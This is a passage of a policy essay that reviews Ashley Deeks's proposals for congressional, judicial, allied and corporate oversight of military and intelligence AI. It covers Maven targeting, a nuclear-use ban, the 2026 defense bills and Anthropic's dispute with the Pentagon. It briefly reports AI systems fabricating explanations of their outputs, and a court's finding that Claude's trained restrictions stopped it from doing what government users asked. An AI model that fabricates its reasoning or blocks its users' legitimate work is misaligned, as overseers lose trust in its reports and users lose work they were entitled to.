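Officials would find it harder to decide later which changes and failures are "significant". In a June 2026 court filing, a senior Pentagon official said that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Deeks's proposal does not specify whether adding Grok, or the tenfold increase in targets, would count as a significant change. Congress could specify this, for example by requiring a new report whenever an agency replaces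 the underlying model, uses the system in a new conflict or doubles the number of targets the system handles each day.

Failures are harder to define. During the first days of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error, and according to the latest reporting that Just Security describes, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If the Pentagon never asks whether Maven contributed to such a strike, it will have no AI failure to report. A better rule would require the Pentagon to report every strike that killed civilians after an AI tool helped select the target, whatever the cause.

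Patel also doubts that members of Congress and their staffs have the expertise to use what they would learn. She asks whether they would need an inventory of the data, or case studies and simulations of how the systems work. Deeks's best answer is a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent staff and a subcommittee on national security, which would serve as an in-house think tank. This would help with the shortage of expertise if the staff had the clearances to see the programs.

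Members of Congress can ask some useful questions with little technical expertise. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. A senator can ask what those numbers are now. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) suggest questions lawmakers can ask defense officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

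In the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Deeks imagined an official admitting that a system had found a missile site in the mountains but also led the military to bomb a village by mistake. Congress could cut off the system's funding until it was accurate enough. Rozenshtein had asked whether any of this reached the inner black box, and Deeks answered "probably not directly". She hoped that officials who expected to be asked for a system's explanation would make sure it produced one. But as she had warned earlier, a system can make up its explanations. Congress would do better to demand error rates, which officials can check against what happened.

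Neither a statute nor a think tank would make Congress want to act. A committee could read and understand every determination and still raise no objection to the tool. When Rozenshtein suggested that competition with China would prevent any real pushback, Deeks said he might well be right.

### The nuclear exception

Deeks usually prefers procedures to bans because they are easier to agree on. Handrinos (2026) reports in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* that she repeated this point at Carnegie Mellon in March 2026. Nuclear weapons are the clear exception, since Deeks's book, according to Patel, proposes prohibiting AI in nuclear command and control. That term ordinarily means the sensors, communications and procedures a president relies on to learn of an attack and order a launch.

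The ban goes further than Deeks did in 2023, when she listed tools that could autonomously initiate the use of nuclear weapons among those needing a presidential determination. The ban is better, because a president who signed a determination for such a tool would be approving in advance a launch that might happen without his ordering it.

It also has the broad support that Deeks doubts most bans could get. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress stopped short of a prohibition in the defense act for fiscal 2025, but it declared it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision.

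The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 defense bill would turn part of this policy into a ban. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the bill prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a ban that a bipartisan group had sought in 2023. The bill leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing the targets of nuclear weapons.

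Deeks's ban appears to be wider than the Senate's. Suppose an AI system analyzes satellite data and wrongly indicates that 200 missiles are on their way. If the president orders a launch in response, a human has made the decision, so nobody has broken the Senate's rule. A ban covering all of command and control would keep the system out of the warning center too, but it would also exclude software that might catch a false alarm that tired officers had missed. Congress could reasonably allow such software, but only as an extra check that could cast doubt on a warning but not confirm one.

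### Rules the executive writes for itself

Deeks observes in the book that only the executive has so far imposed substantive rules on its own national security AI. President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 was the most ambitious attempt. The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) listed prohibited uses and "high-impact" uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to remove humans from nuclear decisions, and they could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. High-impact uses were allowed, but agencies had to assess the risks, test the systems and train the operators.

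Agencies also had to list their high-impact systems every year. Chief AI officers would manage the rules, with privacy and civil liberties offices sharing the oversight. Patel argues that the chief AI officers have to promote AI as well as police it, and that the civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources to do their job. She wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels and let oversight officials answer directly to its committees.

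It is unclear whether the memorandum still binds agencies in December 2026. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it and ordered a review of policies made under that order, but in July 2025 Patel still described the memorandum's requirements in the present tense. This uncertainty is a good argument for a statute, because a president can withdraw a predecessor's memorandum without a vote, and the public may not find out whether agencies still follow it.

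Patel wanted to know what Deeks thought of the executive's own rules, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The complaint is fair. If the executive is the only branch that has made any rules, readers need to know whether those rules are good, and a scholar who prefers procedure should still judge the procedures that exist.

In her Just Security essay, Deeks says that whether or not Congress acts, the executive should create an interagency process to review high-risk AI tools. She would model it on the procedures that Obama and Biden set up for targeted killings and, reportedly, for offensive cyber operations. Lawyers and policymakers from several agencies would examine a proposal before anyone carried it out, so the State Department, for example, might notice a diplomatic risk that the Pentagon had missed.

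The model suits AI tools fairly well, since agencies can review a tool before they use it. But the reviewers have to understand it. Deeks told Rozenshtein and colleagues that she expects power to shift toward the Defense Department and the CIA, which will adopt high-risk AI fastest, and away from State, Justice and the Treasury. If she is right, the agencies that should be asking hard questions will be the least able to do so, though she called the shift a hypothesis and admitted that she had no direct evidence for it.

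Deeks would also like lawyers to meet with developers before anyone builds a system, and to advise on what data it should use or avoid. She doubts that this happens now, especially since agencies buy so many of their tools from companies, and she worries that lawyers will be left on "cleanup duty". Obama's targeted-killing rules lasted only until 2017, when Trump replaced them with looser ones.

Patel suggests that agencies release unclassified summaries of their inventories, which the 2024 memorandum did not require them to publish, or that Congress make them do so. She points out that Congress has already required the government to review important surveillance court opinions for declassification. The public has learned a good deal about how secret programs work from the published versions, though they are often redacted. The Department of Homeland Security's poor record with its public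 inventories suggests that Congress would have to enforce such a rule. Even a bad inventory would be useful, because a reporter or a committee could ask why a known system was missing from it.

Deeks also suggests an expert oversight board, possibly modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch that can see classified programs. Patel agrees but thinks the existing board would need a much larger budget and a wider mission. It would also need protection from the president. In January 2025 Trump removed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum.

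### The surveillance court

Deeks puts little hope in judges. She told Rozenshtein and colleagues that public rulings might have some indirect effect. For example, a decision on police use of facial recognition could make officials wonder whether a secret program has the same constitutional problem. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could do more, since it already works inside the outer black box. Deeks thinks that if the government said an AI tool had helped establish probable cause for surveillance, the court would require information about the tool's training data, parameters and error rates. Patel is less sure, and suggests that Congress require the government to include that information in every application.

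That would still not cover the largest program the court oversees. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, including their communications with Americans. The government targeted nearly 300,000 people under it in 2024. The court doesn't approve each target, but it periodically reviews the program's rules, and Patel wants it to examine the use of AI during those reviews.

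Section 702 lapsed for the first time on June 12, 2026, after attempts at a temporary extension failed (Strauss Center, 2026). The law lets collection continue until the court's current annual authorization expires (McDaniel, 2026). Patel's idea depends on another court review. If Congress has not renewed the section by the time the authorization expires, the court will have no new ground rules to examine, and the agencies may look for other ways to collect the same intelligence with less supervision.

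### Small steps in 2026

At Carnegie Mellon, Deeks predicted that Congress would continue to regulate AI in small steps unless a major crisis prompted broader action. The previous year's defense act was one such step. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists testing standards for public AI models that agencies host on classified systems, and guidelines for removing the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from national security systems.

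Senators became more ambitious in May and June 2026, when they introduced six bills on military AI. One from Chris Coons and Jack Reed would exempt some weapons from review if the secretary of defense found them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and Congress, once notified, did not object. This resembles Deeks's model but gives Congress more power. Gillibrand's bill goes further. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it would require Congress to name a system in a joint resolution before the military could field it, with exemptions for certain categories, such as missile interception and systems whose operators select the targets. Just Security's comparison of the six bills describes many tests, certifications and reports, but no presidential determination like the one Deeks proposed.

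The Senate committee put many of these ideas into its annual defense bill. The bill would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise, intervene in or stop a system's use of force. The Pentagon would have to test systems in realistic conditions, train operators to question them, and keep a repository of failures. The bill would also ban three uses of AI: launching nuclear weapons, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human judgment.

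The senators did agree on some substance, which is a problem for Deeks's view that procedure is the easier place to start. But the third ban depends on the undefined word "appropriate," and senators who want very different limits on autonomous weapons can all vote for "appropriate" judgment. One critic told Responsible Statecraft that the same undefined word in an earlier bill was a loophole likely to make the bill meaningless.

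The House bill is less detailed, but one provision directly relevant to systems like Maven would require the Pentagon to extend its autonomous weapons policy to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. Just Security finds important gaps in the proposals. They include little about AI's role early in the targeting process, before anyone decides to strike, and nothing about how fast an AI-assisted campaign may go. Few require reports on civilian harm. The defense bills mainly cover the Pentagon, whereas Deeks's statute would also cover the CIA.

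None of this had become law by mid-November. The House passed its defense bill 216–212 on July 22, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate's version failed to reach the floor on a 50–46 vote, according to POGO (2026), a government watchdog group, though negotiators could still work from the committee's text. In November, Democrats were trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel from the defense bill (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

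If the Senate's AI provisions survive, they will be a bigger step than Deeks predicted. The war in Iran may count as the crisis she had in mind, since it brought AI targeting to public attention. But the war also gave Democrats their reason to block the bill that contained the provisions.

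## Companies, allies and international rules as outside checks

Congress has not yet passed these rules and judges mostly defer, so Deeks also looks for checks outside the federal government. Technology companies, foreign allies, and American states and cities have no formal duty to oversee the Pentagon or the CIA, but those agencies need their help. Companies build software, allies provide bases and intelligence, and states run elections. In return, an agency may have to tell them something about what it is doing, and they can attach conditions or refuse.

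### What outsiders know and can withhold

Deeks said in the UVA Law webinar that big technology companies like Microsoft and Google gather information that people would call intelligence if a government agency had collected it. They trade it with the government, so they can tell when an official analysis of a cyberattack doesn't match what they have seen. Companies can also decline to sell their technology, and some refused to supply facial recognition software to certain police departments without commitments about its use. Google chose not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which grew into the Maven Smart System, because it worried that the military would use its tools for targeted killings.

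Google's departure did not stop Maven, because other contractors took over the work. In 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

States and localities look like even weaker checks. Deeks described them as "if not active checks, at least players." They often control regional power grids and water systems, so federal officials share intelligence with them about threats to those systems. This gives governors some insight into cyber defense but not into targeting programs abroad. States could matter more for surveillance at home. For example, a state might refuse to let federal agents run facial recognition on its driver's license photos.

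Allies are a more promising check. Deeks mentions NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and AUKUS, a defense pact among Australia, Britain and the United States. Allied officials take part in classified operations, are bound by their own countries' laws, and can object when Americans act improperly. She told Rozenshtein and colleagues that allies might stay cautious about AI even if everyone in Washington wanted to race China, and that the United States might slow down to keep their cooperation.

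NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 shows both the power of allies to check American operations and the limits of that power. Allied governments reviewed sensitive targets, and France objected to strikes on bridges in Belgrade. President Jacques Chirac later took credit for sparing the bridges that were still standing. But American commanders kept some missions, including those flown by stealth bombers, on a separate list that the allies did not see. In 2025 Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal, but the strikes continued.

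AI makes this kind of review harder. A French official could look at a map and object to a bridge, but nobody in Paris could review 1,000 targets in a day. An ally would have to examine the software beforehand, and ask what data trained it and how often it mistakes a civilian building for a military one. Deeks imagines allies explaining their systems to one another, but they first have to settle some questions about data. *Introduction to the Symposium*, Deeks's preface to a 2020 collection in the journal AJIL Unbound, describes an essay by Steven Hill, who had recently been NATO's legal adviser. Hill wanted the allies to agree on who owns the data that AI needs, who may use it and how they share it, which is difficult because their privacy laws differ.

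### The trouble with relying on contractors

Deeks is ambivalent about companies. In passages of the book that Patel quotes, she warns that their involvement worsens the double black box problem. Companies "could be careless or untruthful about the training data they use," misrepresent how reliable their systems are, or resist sharing their algorithms with the government.

Patel doubts that technology companies will restrain the government at all. AI companies have pushed hard for agencies to adopt their products in the name of national security, and often warn that regulation would hamper innovation. They also have little reason to embarrass agencies whose contracts they want.

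A few months after Patel's review, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, was in a serious dispute with the Pentagon.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon considered it essential to be able to use Claude "for all legal purposes." The two sides also disagreed about emergencies. According to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in December 2025 whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's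 view said it had offered to accommodate missile defense.

*A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms, and that the company refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but gave his own department six months for the transition. Days later, The Washington Post reported that the military was using Claude in the war with Iran.

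Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two different rules. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban in March, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company illegally. A ruling there that summer held that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

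The Pentagon won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit on September 25 by two votes to one. The decision depended on a 2018 law that lets an agency exclude a supplier if someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed. The majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because it concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

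CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling stretches the idea of a supply chain risk and leaves other contractors uncertain. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not ruled by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

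Patel was wrong about the motives of at least one company, but has so far been mostly right about the result. The Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic by September. Just Security reported in August that agreements with AI companies had opened the way for their models to run on top secret systems. As Deeks had cautioned, a company has leverage only while the government needs it, and the Pentagon took little more than six months to replace most of what Anthropic had provided.

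The refusal still showed the public that the Pentagon would not accept limits on AI beyond those already in the law, and it led to two courts having to examine the government's reasons. A company that quietly withdrew would have lost the same business without the public learning any of this.

But companies object only to the uses they dislike. The same Just Security article cites reports that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency deploy its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. If those reports are right, Anthropic resisted autonomous weapons but assisted in the field where Deeks most fears an accidental war. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), companies have tried to set limits through usage policies because clear government frameworks are missing. Those policies are a poor substitute, since voters can't remove Amodei and a competitor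 can offer looser terms.

The ruling for the Pentagon involved a different concern about contractors from the one Deeks raised. She worried that companies would hide how their systems work, while the government feared that a company could change its model's behavior in ways the government could not predict. That fear is reasonable, since a commander needs to know that a tool will work. But Anthropic had stated its two main limits openly, in a contract. If companies lose business for disclosing what their models won't do, some may stop disclosing it, which will make the inner box harder to see into.

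### Why Deeks does not expect a treaty

International agreements not to use certain systems could leave Congress and other overseers with less to check. Many advocates of such agreements look to nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons.

Deeks thinks the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is deeply flawed. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, governments build them, they have few civilian uses, and inspectors can count them. AI is nearly the opposite on each point. An inspector could count a country's drones but could not tell by looking at one whether it chooses its own targets, and a software update could change that overnight.

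Deeks (2023), in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, argues that hostile cyber operations are the better guide. Governments have spent years trying to agree on rules for hacking one another, with modest results. She expects AI to follow a similar course unless an international crisis intervenes:

- Most states will agree that existing international law applies to AI, and will argue about how.
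- Large groups of states will adopt vague norms that bind nobody.
- Close allies will work out more detailed standards on matters such as testing and approval by senior officials.
- Individual governments will announce their own policies.
- Governments will use sanctions, prosecutions, espionage and covert action against rivals they think are misusing AI.

Indictments have a mixed record against cyberattacks. The Justice Department has indicted Chinese, Russian and Iranian officials over attacks on targets such as dams and elections, but it rarely gets to try them. Deeks values the indictments mainly because they signal what the United States considers unacceptable. Governments also make joint public accusations. In the webinar, Deeks suggested that a state that captured a rival's autonomous system could leak its code.

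These methods may work less well for AI, because an accuser first has to know what happened. Deeks gave the example of a Turkish drone that reporters suspected had operated in fully autonomous mode, though they had trouble confirming it. The damage from a strike doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target. Deeks also told Rozenshtein and colleagues that she expected small groups of allies to develop their detailed standards in private, so the most useful rules might end up inside the outer black box.

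The American Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy fits Deeks's forecast well. The State Department launched it in February 2023, a month before her paper appeared. States that endorse it say they will test military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. It is not binding and provides for no inspections. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, though not China or Russia. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, the limit on military AI that Deeks most clearly supports, but the United States removed this provision before other governments signed on.

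Since then, even weak commitments have become harder to get. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed nonbinding principles, and neither the United States nor China did. In late 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 states supported. A UN expert group has discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any major military power can block a treaty there. The European Union's AI Act binds its members but excludes defense entirely.

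Patel agrees that a deal is unlikely soon, but says such norms often take decades. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and approved the text of a binding treaty on civil and political rights 18 years later. The treaty took effect after another 10 years, once enough countries had joined. She sees the campaign against "killer robots", the summits and the UN consultations as slow, early work on a similar project.

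This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the talks are pointless. It is a weaker objection to Deeks, who limited her forecast to the near term and made an exception for a crisis. Twenty-eight years is also a long time to wait for rules on a technology that changes every few months. A treaty that named particular systems would be out of date before it took effect, so a lasting treaty would have to regulate what systems do, such as attacking people without a human decision.

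Governments can get some use from the treaties they already have. Another AJIL Unbound contributor, Daragh Murray, argues that before states deploy AI, they should borrow a test from European human rights law and state their objective, why they need AI to achieve it and how they will use it. The United States is not bound by that law, but many of its allies are, and an ally that had to answer those questions about a shared system could ask the US government the same questions. Old treaties can also be hard to apply to new technology. Bryant Walker Smith's essay examines two road traffic conventions, from 1949 and 1968, which require every vehicle to have a driver. Governments have had to argue about what that requirement means for self-driving cars.

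### When the lawyers have AI too

Deeks has also asked what AI could do for the people who write and apply international law. Deeks (2020), in *High-Tech International Law*, imagines the United States and Russia negotiating an extradition treaty. American lawyers and data scientists use software to identify the typical and unusual terms in Russia's 50 existing extradition treaties, so they know what Russia will probably ask for. They search Russian social media, learn that the clause on political offenses will be contentious, and draft it accordingly. During the talks, they film the Russian negotiators with concealed cameras and use emotion recognition software to look for signs of deception.

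The first part of this example has aged very well, since a language model can now easily compare 50 treaties. The last part has aged badly because faces are an unreliable guide to what people feel, let alone to whether they are lying, and a delegation that discovered the cameras would probably leave the talks.

Software could also help governments in disputes. Before an arbitration, a government could use it to analyze the arbitrators' past decisions, see which arguments had persuaded them and estimate its chance of winning. Private law firms were already analyzing judges' decisions this way when Deeks wrote. In a diplomatic dispute, a government could use software to find settlements that outsiders had proposed or to follow the public's reaction. Deeks also considers the possibility that governments would try to manipulate that reaction.

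The most interesting use may be finding customary international law, the unwritten rules that come from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers have to look for this practice in statements, statutes and votes from nearly 200 countries, so they tend to rely on the few that publish a lot in languages they read. Software could search far more widely, which would give smaller countries more weight. But it can find only what governments have put on record. For national security AI, it would find official statements about restraint but not the classified practice that might contradict them.

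Some scholars, including Thomas Burri, doubted that international law offers enough data for AI to give sound legal assessments. Deeks replies that other researchers had already shown otherwise, though she cautions that people should keep making the decisions. She also warns American and European lawyers that their skepticism won't stop China from using these tools to gain an advantage, a point she repeated for a wider audience in *What Could International Lawyers Do With High-Tech Tools?* (2020).

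Deeks expected cheap, simple AI tools to help weaker states, whose foreign ministries have few lawyers, and advanced tools to widen the gap between strong states and everyone else. The cheap tools have improved greatly since 2020, and a small ministry can now use a model to read thousands of investment treaties for the price of a subscription. Powerful states' remaining advantage is mostly in data that only they have, such as intercepted messages and decades of their own negotiating records. Small countries could narrow that gap a little by pooling their records, but they would still lack the intelligence that powerful states collect.
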